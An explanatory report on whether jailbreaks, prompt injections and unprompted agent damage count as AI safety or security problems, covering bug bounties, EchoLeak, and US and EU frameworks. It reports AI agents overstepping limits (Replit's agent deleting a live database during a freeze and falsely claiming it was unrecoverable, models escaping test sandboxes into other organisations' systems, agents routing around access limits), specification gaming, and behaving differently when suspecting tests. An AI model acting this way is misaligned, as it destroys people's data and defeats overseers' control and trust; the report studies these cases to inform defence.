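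Qi and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Tsipras and others showing that models trained to resist manipulated inputs can lose accuracy on unaltered ones. Part of the reason is that some clues are useful in ordinary data but easy to fake. A model that checks customers' photographs of damaged goods might rely on faint textures that usually indicate a real crack. If fraudsters can add those textures to a picture, a robust model has to ignore them and will misjudge more of the genuine photographs. Work from 2022 found a similar conflict between resisting attackers and coping with natural changes in the data. These results are now dated and mostly concern image classifiers. They show that the conflict can occur but provide little evidence of its size in current language models.

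In 2026 the downside is easier to see in the filters that developers put around a model. According to paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a personal blog, Anthropic released the same weights under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Anthropic's table showed a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, which a footnote attributed to cybersecurity safeguards interfering with unrelated tasks. Because the weights were identical, the gap is a fairly direct measure of how much performance ordinary users lose to the safeguards. A few weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described a similar deliberate choice to set a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks while the company worked on reducing false alarms.

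Some filters also hand a flagged request to an older model. In its report on Opus 5, Anthropic found that Opus 5 combined with its fallback, Opus 4.8, was slightly less aligned on some measures than Opus 5 alone. It still judged the combination safer overall, because the older model is less capable of doing harm. But in the coding tests, more than ten times as many injection attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. paddo reports that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A safeguard against one kind of misuse can therefore send some work to a model that is easier to hijack.

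Watermarks can work well on average and still fail in the worst case. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer builds into the text or images a model generates, so that software can later recognise them as machine-made. This helps with honest labelling, because if most sellers on the retailer's site leave the pattern alone, the retailer can label most AI-written product descriptions correctly. But every watermarked text has an equivalent with the same meaning and no watermark, which a determined forger can look for. Qi and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2023 suggesting that perfect detection may be impossible. They warn that policymakers may write labelling rules that serve the safety purpose well and then expect the same rules to stop forgers.

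A defence that an attacker can beat can still be worth keeping. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 study of image classifiers by Hendrycks and Dietterich, in which a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made models substantially better at handling ordinary image corruption. A security reviewer might have rejected that defence as broken, although it would have prevented accidents.

### Reporting only one number

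A company that reports only an average success rate may buy the wrong product. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models acting as web agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed attacks and then with an attacker who could revise each attack, up to 64 attempts in all. Against the fixed attacks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed on 0.49% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 2.05%, so GPT-5.5 looked about four times as safe. Once the attacker could adapt, GPT-5.5 failed on 65.23% and Sonnet 5 on 30.66%. Calculating the 64-attempt failure rates from the fixed-attack results, as if each attempt were independent, gives about 27% for GPT-5.5 and 73% for Sonnet 5, which ranks them in the wrong order.

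A report of zero successful attacks should also give the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but Anthropic obtained it with its strongest safeguards on and ten attempts per scenario, or 1,290 in total. If those attempts were independent, a true success rate as high as 1 in 430 would be consistent with seeing no successes, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

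The opposite mistake is to report only whether anyone broke the system. Attackers broke all 13 models in the competition, so a board that saw only this result could conclude that the choice of model doesn't matter, despite the seventeenfold difference in success per attempt. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a filter to Claude Mythos 5 in its coding tests, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The changes are small enough to be chance, but a company could have called the filter an improvement or a setback depending on which figure it published.

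A worst-case score also leaves out customers who aren't attacking the agent. If the retailer made its agent refuse every unusual refund request, red-teamers would probably find it harder to steal money. But the agent would also deny refunds to more customers with unusual, valid claims, and those denials would not appear in the red team's report.

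## Are jailbreaks and prompt injections safety failures or security flaws?

Security specialists widely treat prompt injection as a security flaw, but they disagree about jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user defeats rules that the developer set, whereas in a prompt injection, a third party turns the system against its user.

The swindler who jailbroke the retailer's agent to write his letters was its user, and the agent did what he asked. In a prompt injection, the agent follows instructions from someone other than its user. For example, an employee might ask it to summarise the day's complaints, and a hidden line in one of them could make it email customers' addresses to the person who wrote that complaint.

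*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, classifies prompt injection and data theft as security issues, and hate speech and other harmful content as safety issues. This classification mixes methods of attack, such as prompt injection, with results, such as hate speech. A jailbreak is an attack that usually results in harmful content, so it fits both categories. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes more generally that AI flaws often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

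### Why prompt injection counts as security

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack that security teams have handled for decades. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something like a name, and a badly written website runs it, treating data as code. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as the latest and perhaps most severe instance of this problem.

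Li and colleagues give the example of a web page with hidden instructions that make a browsing agent read the user's calendar and send the entries to an attacker's server. This is a security problem under the intent, design and property tests, because an attacker caused it, the agent departed from its intended behaviour, and confidential data reached someone who had no right to it. It is also one under the object test if the user's data counts as part of the system. Li and colleagues wrote the paper for Perplexity, which sells such agents, but their argument rests on a principle that long predates the company.

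The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak confidential data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the same public catalogue as flaws in browsers and operating systems.

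A number in that catalogue identifies a specific flaw in a product. It doesn't mean that the vendor has stopped the model from following instructions it finds in data. A numbered flaw in an AI product may not involve the model at all. Li and colleagues cite CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw that let an attacker run code on a user's computer after a single click. The attack didn't depend on the model's behaviour.

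### Is a guardrail worth defending for its own sake?

A guardrail is a trained refusal or a filter that stops a model from producing certain outputs. Some critics see little reason to worry about jailbreaks because getting past a guardrail often achieves very little. Qi and colleagues report that these critics point to the standard demonstration, in which a researcher gets a model to explain how to build a bomb. The critics argue that the explanation is inappropriate but too naive and impractical to put anyone in much more danger.

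Qi and colleagues argue that a security researcher can treat the guardrail itself as the thing to protect, so it has failed if an attacker can break it, whatever the model then writes. They call the contest between guardrail attackers and defenders a self-contained security game, which researchers can study separately from the harm that follows. They expect that harm to grow as models become more powerful. A developer who waits for dangerous answers before learning how to make refusals hard to bypass may not have enough time.

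In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes notices of software vulnerabilities, also issued a numbered vulnerability note for two jailbreaks, as it would for an ordinary software flaw. The note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), reported that the first jailbreak affected eight AI services and the second affected seven, with almost the same prompt wording working on each service. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but considered the risk higher because the weakness was so widespread.

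DeepSeek, one of the developers it notified, disagreed with the classification. The reporter had apparently got the model to reveal its internal settings, but DeepSeek concluded that the model had made them up and that no information had leaked. It therefore considered this a traditional jailbreak "rather than an architectural-level vulnerability", but promised to keep improving the model's protections.

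The main objection to Qi and colleagues' view is that when a user asks for harmful content and gets it, and no data has leaked or changed, the developer has a content problem rather than a security flaw. A security engineer has no intruder to remove and often no faulty code to fix. The user may also have gained nothing he couldn't find elsewhere. Google (2023) used that reasoning in its early rules for AI bug reports, which excluded harmful answers already available online.

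The objection is convincing for mild outputs, and Qi and colleagues concede that the hazards from the jailbroken models of 2024 were moderate. They also limit their argument to properties that are critical to the system. Without that limit, it would cover a customer who gets the refund agent to write a rude poem, which few security teams want to be responsible for. But someone has to decide which guardrails are critical, and the obvious way is to ask how much harm would follow if each one failed. Microsoft (2024) uses that standard when it says that a jailbreak's severity depends on the guardrail it bypasses. A security team can test whether a guardrail holds without knowing much about the harm it prevents, but it can't decide on its own which guardrails deserve the effort.

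### What vendors pay researchers to report

AI vendors have to settle the question in practice, because some team has to handle each report that outside researchers send. Many vendors run bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting flaws that qualify under the program's rules.

The table combines several programmes. Google opened its current AI bounty in October 2025. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describe its rules. The Microsoft entries come from the company's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced a separate safety bounty in March. Anthropic has a security bounty, with a policy dated May 2026, and a second programme for jailbreaks, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

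| Vendor | Jailbreaks and harmful content | Prompt injection | Who receives the report | Top payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Excluded | Qualifies if it causes certain harms, such as data theft | The bounty programme for qualifying flaws; AI safety teams, through feedback buttons in the product, for content | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
| Microsoft | Excluded from payment | Qualifies if it affects the security of someone other than the attacker | The security response centre for both, with content marked "AI derived harm" | $8,000 for manipulating a model's responses; $30,000 for some other flaws |
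| OpenAI | Excluded, apart from occasional private programmes | Qualifies for the safety bounty if it works at least half the time | The safety and security bounty teams, which can pass reports to each other | $7,500 in the safety bounty |
| Anthropic | Excluded from the security bounty; some jailbreaks qualify for the second programme | Not mentioned by name in the security policy | The security bounty for code and infrastructure; a separate email address for jailbreaks and content | $35,000 for a jailbreak in the second programme |

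Google's AI bug bounty program seems to judge a prompt injection by its consequences and doesn't pay merely because the injection worked. That would explain why SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections are out of scope, while Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two as examples of bugs that qualify. One makes a Google Home device unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. SecurityWeek's list of qualifying attacks supports this reading, since it includes changing a victim's account and leaking sensitive information without approval. Google pays $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in its main products, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives the higher maximum.

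Google takes content reports through feedback buttons rather than its bounty programme, partly for practical reasons. Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the buttons record details, such as the model version and the user's context, that the safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. A bounty report about a single bad answer might omit these details, and correcting that answer would do little for the next user who phrases the question differently.

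Microsoft also rates the severity of AI flaws. It rates a prompt injection as critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or to act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating is important. EchoLeak fits the critical category. Microsoft gives content problems no severity rating and decides only whether each one is in scope for investigation. This applies to rude language and to the most serious items on its list, such as information about chemical or biological weapons that isn't readily available to the public.

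OpenAI accepts reports of the same kind of prompt injection but classifies them as safety issues. Its safety bounty covers reports that pose real risks "even if they don’t meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". The first example it lists is an outsider's text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. A researcher could therefore report similar findings to Microsoft as a security flaw and to OpenAI as a safety issue. OpenAI's safety and security teams sort the reports together, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the right category. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum reward of $7,500 for severe problems that researchers can reproduce consistently.

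The requirement that an injection work at least half the time saves OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that would be useful to a criminal. An injected email that succeeds one time in ten would not qualify, although an attacker could send more of them. The threshold is a reasonable way to sort reports, but a company that runs agents shouldn't use it to decide which attacks are dangerous.

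Anthropic's security policy limits the bounty to infrastructure and code, and directs reports of jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations to the separate address. The policy does cover some failures of control over agents. For instance, Anthropic welcomes reports of ways to bypass the screen where Claude Code, its coding agent, asks permission to run a command. Many of these reports will count as duplicates, however, because a broader fix is already under way. A prompt injection that exploited such a flaw could presumably qualify, but the policy doesn't state this.

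Reports can get different treatment depending on where they go. In its policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days but sets no deadline for jailbreaks sent to the other address. In iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December, a researcher alleges that the company doesn't answer emails pointing out its models' failures and that a jailbreak still works. One person's complaint is weak evidence of how Anthropic handles reports in general, but it shows why a researcher might prefer to have a finding classified as a vulnerability.

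### Separate bounties for dangerous jailbreaks

Anthropic's second programme offers the highest payment in the table, up to $35,000, for a new universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works across a wide range of requests. The jailbreak has to get past a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers and extract detailed answers to harmful questions about biology. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier, smaller programme, which the company ran in 2025 on filters it hadn't yet released to the public.

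OpenAI has offered similar rewards. In July, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to look for a universal jailbreak in ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can take actions. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions without triggering moderation. The first team to do it with several prompts would receive $10,000.

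These programmes closely resemble the security game that Qi and colleagues describe. The developer names a guardrail, invites skilled attackers and pays whoever breaks it. A general technique earns more than a single phrase that happens to work because it shows that the guardrail is weak. But the developers have chosen guardrails that protect against very serious harm, and Anthropic's payment also depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are, so a jailbreak that defeated the filter but produced plausible, false answers about biology could earn little.

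Anthropic has different disclosure rules for security vulnerabilities and jailbreaks. Under its security policy, it supports researchers' right to publish their findings, provided they coordinate the timing and wait for written confirmation. Participants in the jailbreak programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish even a resolved jailbreak without permission. The stricter rule makes sense if variants of an old jailbreak might still work on the next model or on a competitor's, but it also means that companies deploying these models learn less about how the guardrails fail.

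Mozilla's 0DIN bounty program, which covers models from many developers, comes closer to treating guardrails in general as security boundaries. Its *Program Scope* lists guardrails beside a model's weights under "model security boundaries", but bypassing a guardrail earns $500 to $1,000, while extracting the weights earns $15,000. For many of the models, 0DIN also rejects jailbreaks that produce information about illicit substances, so eligibility depends on the subject of the answer as well as the broken guardrail.

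### The test behind the rules

The property test predicts most of these decisions. Google and Microsoft pay for a prompt injection when it leaks or changes someone's data, or uses someone's privileges. They don't pay for a jailbreak that only produces bad text, which usually leaves confidentiality, integrity and availability intact. The intent and design tests do worse. Under either one, a deliberate jailbreak should qualify as a security flaw, because it is an attack and makes the model do something its developer tried to prevent.

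Microsoft adds that the victim must be someone other than the attacker. This rules out many reports in which researchers manipulate their own chatbot sessions and harm nobody. It doesn't fully explain why jailbreaks are excluded, because the swindler's letters do have victims. But a security team could tighten every permission in the retailer's system without making the letters less persuasive.

OpenAI's safety bounty fits the property test less well. It accepts reports of harmful actions by agents even where no data leaks, provided the report shows plausible and material harm. It may also accept other flaws that lead directly to user harm, if the researcher can identify specific steps to fix them. Acceptance depends on the harm and the available fix, and very little on whether the flaw is classed as a security issue.

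Bounty rules are also imperfect evidence of what vendors consider a security problem. Anthropic's security bounty excludes denial-of-service attacks, phishing, physical intrusion and compromises by insiders, all of which are still security problems. Companies exclude some attacks because testing them would disrupt customers or break the law, and others because outsiders can't do much to help fix them. Where a vendor sends jailbreak reports is therefore better evidence than whether its bounty excludes jailbreaks. Google sends content problems to its safety teams, whereas Microsoft takes them through its security portal and gives them a separate label.

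The rules are least helpful when a user attacks the company that deployed the agent. Suppose a customer tells the refund agent to ignore its limit, and it pays him $2,000 for a $20 cushion. He is the user, as in a jailbreak, but he has broken the retailer's rule and taken its money. Under the property test this is a security failure, because the payment records now contain a refund that nobody authorised. The model's vendor might reasonably see it as only a jailbreak, because a user persuaded the model to ignore a rule.

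If the retailer built the agent itself, the vendor may not accept the report. For example, a Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty that ran in February and March 2026 excluded flaws caused by the insecure design of user-created agents. The retailer therefore needs an owner for this risk, whatever the vendor calls it. Microsoft's 2024 advice was to assume that any generative model could be susceptible to jailbreaking and to limit the damage if it happens. For the refund agent, that means the payment system should enforce the refund limit, so that a customer can't get around it by persuading the agent.

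## Whose problem is an AI agent that does damage without an attacker?

In January 2026 the US government listed damage of this kind as a security risk, although its officials have since classified it in other ways. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public that month how to secure AI agents. In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), CAISI set aside the flaws that agents share with other software and concentrated on risks from the machine-learning models inside them. It listed three:

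- attacks on a model, through poisoned training data or through hostile material, such as a prompt injection, that the model reads while working;
- models in which someone has deliberately placed a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off;
- uncompromised models, which nobody has attacked, poisoned or given a backdoor, but whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability.

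CAISI's examples of the last risk were specification gaming and the pursuit of misaligned objectives. Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a task in a way that the people who set it didn't intend. For instance, NIST found that some models, which no outsider had tampered with, cheated on tests of hacking skill by crashing a server with a generic denial-of-service attack instead of exploiting the weakness the test was about.

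CAISI applied the property test to misalignment, a subject that came from safety research. Under its wording, a misaligned goal becomes a security risk only when pursuing it exposes, alters or destroys data, or disables a system. Suppose the retailer tells its refund agent to reduce the number of open complaints. If the agent deletes complaints, the retailer loses data and has a security problem. If it wears customers down until they withdraw their complaints, the goal has gone wrong in much the same way, but this isn't a security risk under CAISI's wording because no data or system is affected.

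### What respondents and officials made of it

NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats is holding back adoption. They also widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an independent digest of more than 80 filings, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) found that respondents generally considered prompt injection the leading threat. Uncompromised models therefore seem to have received less attention than attackers, though some respondents did focus on these models. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, asked for faster research on misalignment and on scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it.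 Anthropic and Microsoft both objected that official definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

Anthropic argued that NIST's frameworks assume either an outside attacker or a person deliberately misusing the system. In its first example, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. If 900 emails arrived last month, 400 came from that person over the years and 30 fit both descriptions, the agent deletes 1,270 emails instead of 30.

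Anthropic's other examples involve agents that get around limits on their access. One has no access to email, so it passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another can't enter the personnel system, but it works out employees' salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information, all of which it is allowed to read.

US law defines a cybersecurity incident partly as an event that jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". Anthropic contends that neither part of this test fits its examples, because the agents arguably had authority and the harm often lies in actions rather than in the state of any data. This argument is more convincing for the calendar message than for the emails. The user lost 1,240 messages he wanted to keep, which is plainly a loss of availability. The salary case is less clear. The agent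 opened no forbidden document, but it inferred something the company had tried to keep from it, and database researchers have long treated such inference as a threat to confidentiality.

The second half of the legal definition, which Anthropic's argument leaves out, covers violations of security policies and acceptable-use policies, whether or not anyone's data is at risk. A company could arguably bring many agent accidents within the definition by stating in those policies what its agents may not do.

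NIST's classification of specification gaming changed within months. The January request, for which Cihon was the named contact, treated it as a security risk. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction, and they put specification gaming under malfunction. The two documents may be compatible, since the request was mainly about preventing damage and the slides were about responding to it. But a company that used both would have to explain why its security team should prevent an event that it would later record as a malfunction.

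In October, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) introduced a separate term, "control incident". Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines it as an incident in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so a successful prompt injection doesn't count as the main cause of a control incident. The agencies call an event a cybersecurity incident when a system or its information is the target, and a control incident when the AI system is the source, so one event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without instructions. An unauthorised payment might be only a control incident.

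The new term gives companies a name for the refund agent's unprompted deletion of records. It fits less well when an agent misreads a real instruction, as in Anthropic's first example, where the user did tell the agent to delete emails. The guidance is also voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may apply to companies that deploy them. By Anthropic's count, all seven illustrative examples in NIST's older incident response guidelines begin with "an attacker". NIST listed updating those guidelines as future work in a November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

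### Incidents without an attacker

The best-known case involves Replit, whose AI agent builds software from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying it out. Fortune (2025), citing his social media posts, reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems.

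Lemkin's business suffered the loss. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the agent also falsely claimed that he couldn't restore the data. The agent evidently had enough access to run destructive commands on the live database, and the freeze didn't remove that access because it was only an instruction, which nothing in the system enforced.

Tom's Hardware quotes messages in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and run commands without permission. These messages are poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour that has little to do with the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, posted on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He didn't blame the customer, and said that Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

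Amazon responded differently to a similar story in February 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's own coding agents had caused at least two outages at its cloud division, AWS. According to TechTarget, an anonymous source told the newspaper that one agent, Kiro, had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says the outage lasted 13 hours. It adds that the tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator and that no second person had to review their changes.

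Amazon called the cause "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and argued that the same misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. It said the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It also said the second outage never happened.

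That is probably true, but it explains only why the deletion was possible. A careful engineer with the same access might have chosen a less drastic fix, and Amazon's statement doesn't address the report that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Neither account is disinterested or easy to check, since Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Replit accepted the blame for its agent and Amazon blamed a user, but both companies tightened access in similar ways. Amazon now requires peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

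In other cases, the damage reached companies that weren't using the agent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. They then got into the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic reviewed its own tests in response, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

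OpenAI had tried to keep its models isolated, so it could reasonably describe the event as a failure of control. For Hugging Face it was an intrusion, and its security staff had to treat it as one whatever the cause. A company can therefore have a security incident even when the organisation responsible for the agent intended no attack.

### Accidental loss as a security breach

Security teams dealt with accidents long before AI agents existed, and European law supports treating some accidents as security matters. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" or exposure of personal data, so a breach doesn't require an attacker. If the refund agent deletes several thousand European customers' order histories, the retailer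 may have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it. The main exception is a breach unlikely to put those people's rights or freedoms at risk.

This approach has the same problem as the property test if it is extended to everything an agent does, because most malfunctions change some record. An agent that enters a wrong postcode, for example, has accidentally altered a customer's personal data. ANSSI's definition of AI cybersecurity avoids this problem by requiring an attacker, but it also excludes an agent's accidental deletion of an entire database.

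The GDPR's definition covers only personal data, so it wouldn't apply to the retailer's deleted price files. It also requires a breach of security, and under the same law, companies must consider accidental loss when they choose security measures. If the retailer let its agent delete thousands of records without a check or a usable backup, the deletion shows that its measures were inadequate. The wrong postcode probably doesn't show that, if the agent had a good reason to edit the field and no sensible control would have caught the mistake.

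This narrower reading of "breach of security" gives a company a workable rule for accidents. An accident is a security matter if a control that the company should have had would have prevented or reversed the damage. The Replit deletion qualifies, since Replit soon began adding such a control. Bad advice and many small errors do not, and they may fit better under reliability, which Princeton researchers urged NIST to help measure. A regulator might interpret "breach of security" more broadly.

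The GDPR also lets the company decide how to divide the work. The duty to notify falls on the retailer as a whole. The 72-hour deadline is a good reason to involve the security team early, but it doesn't justify making that team responsible for finding out why the agent mistook thousands of customers for duplicates.

### The agent as an insider

Companies already protect themselves against insiders, people who have valid passwords. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the telecommunications company Ericsson called agents "new insiders" in its filing. Like human insiders, agents have genuine credentials and their actions may look like ordinary work, so a search for intruders can miss an agent that is doing damage. Anthropic notes that NIST's advice on detecting incidents focuses on unauthorised access, stolen credentials and abnormal network traffic.

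It also helps with Anthropic's point about authority. A cashier may have the key to the safe without having the right to empty it. Similarly, Replit's agent had technical permission to change the database but no authority to do so during the freeze. The software could detect only the permission. The user in Anthropic's email example is in a weaker position because the agent had both permission and an instruction that supported its interpretation.

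Security teams usually distinguish malicious insiders from careless ones, but an agent doesn't fit either description well. It lacks a malicious insider's motives, such as a grudge against the retailer or debts to pay off. Calling the damage an accident is also misleading, because an agent can look for another route when something blocks it, as Anthropic's calendar agent did. An agent with a harmless goal can resemble an attacker in this respect because it keeps looking for ways to finish its task.

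NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to assume, when designing their controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. If the retailer's payment system blocks refunds above 50 dollars but its voucher system has no limit, an agent told to satisfy every customer might issue a 500-dollar voucher instead. A tester who looks only for random errors could easily miss this, but a security tester would probably try the voucher system early.

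The comparison is less useful for choosing remedies. Employers rely partly on the threat of dismissal, which doesn't deter software. A careless employee usually makes mistakes in one job at a time, while a bad tendency in a model can appear in every copy the retailer runs. However, the retailer can test an agent on thousands of trial tasks before giving it any real access, which wouldn't be practical with a job applicant.

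Some controls work regardless of why an agent acts as it does. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that several respondents, including the security company CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, wanted at least one layer outside the model to enforce fixed rules. Security teams have a strong claim to own these rules because they already manage access for people and other software. They have a weaker claim to own the agent's judgement, because knowing how to restrict access doesn't help much in finding out why an agent misunderstood an instruction.

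### How often agents leave their limits

Security teams already handle some of this work. Gartner analyst Craig Porter told a 2026 conference that companies' own agents now commonly cause unintended events that CISOs and their teams have to manage, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. He also predicted that internal violations will cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions, but this forecast is weak evidence of how common such events are now.

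Developers' tests provide better numbers. Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes Mythos 5.2's lower tendency to escape in controlled tests.

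This is a large improvement. In 1,000 similar scenarios, Mythos 5.2 would go outside the sandbox about 31 times and Mythos 5 about 390 times. An average rate is more informative here than for prompt injection, because no attacker is choosing the inputs that work best. But the retailer can't apply the 3.1% figure directly to its refund agent. Anthropic weakened the sandbox for these tests, which probably raised the rate, and handling refunds may give an agent fewer reasons to look for other credentials.

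Another problem could make the figure too low. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model is more careful when it suspects it is being tested, it may go outside its limits more often at a company where it sees no sign of a test.

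## How do published frameworks and official bodies draw the line?

Published frameworks mostly agree on how to classify prompt injections and false answers, although they define safety and security differently. They disagree about jailbreaks, and most have no clear category for an agent that deletes data without being told to.

Four documents are worth comparing because their authors and readers differ. Cisco, which sells network equipment and AI security products, published a framework for companies in December 2025. Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail in April 2025 and updated it in June 2026. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has a "Safety and Security" chapter for developers of the most advanced models. The International AI Safety Report, which researchers write for policymakers with guidance from more than 100 experts,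 reached its second edition in February 2026.

### How the documents define the two words

Cisco's framework (Chang et al.) defines AI safety by how a system behaves, meaning whether it is ethical, reliable, fair, transparent and in line with human values. It defines security as covering unauthorised use, attacks on availability, loss of integrity and accountability, which for agents means keeping their actions transparent, auditable and controllable. Both definitions therefore include transparency. If the refund agent keeps no record of why it turned a customer down, the retailer could classify that as either a safety or a security problem.

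Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) defines security failures as those that compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures as those that affect the responsible implementation of AI, often by harming users or society. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) lists 27 failure modes, 16 under security and 11 under safety. The safety failures include insufficient transparency and accountability. In the paper's example, an employer uses an AI system to help set annual rewards, and some employees sue for discrimination. The employer can't explain the decisions because the system never recorded how it reached them.

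NVIDIA's *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* places auditability under trustworthiness rather than under safety or security. It treats trustworthiness as a wider quality that combines safety and security with practices such as testing. A company that used all three vendors' definitions would have three possible owners for the same missing log.

The EU code's glossary defines neither "safety" nor "security". According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, developers can rely on the Safety and Security chapter to meet the AI Act's obligations for models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have those obligations. The retailer isn't one of them, but the developer of its model may be.

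The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* separates safety from security by what developers promise to do. Safety mitigations limit what a model does and who can use it. For example, a developer might filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give access only to vetted users at first. Security mitigations protect the model and its infrastructure against unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft.

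This is close to the object test, with the model as the object. Developers don't have to make the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The safety commitment has no such exemption. The code's definition of insider threats also covers cases with no human attacker, including accidental leaks and AI models that copy their own weights out of secure storage. But the security chapter isn't meant to protect customers' order histories, so even if a developer follows it fully, the retailer learns little about how well the refund agent protects them.

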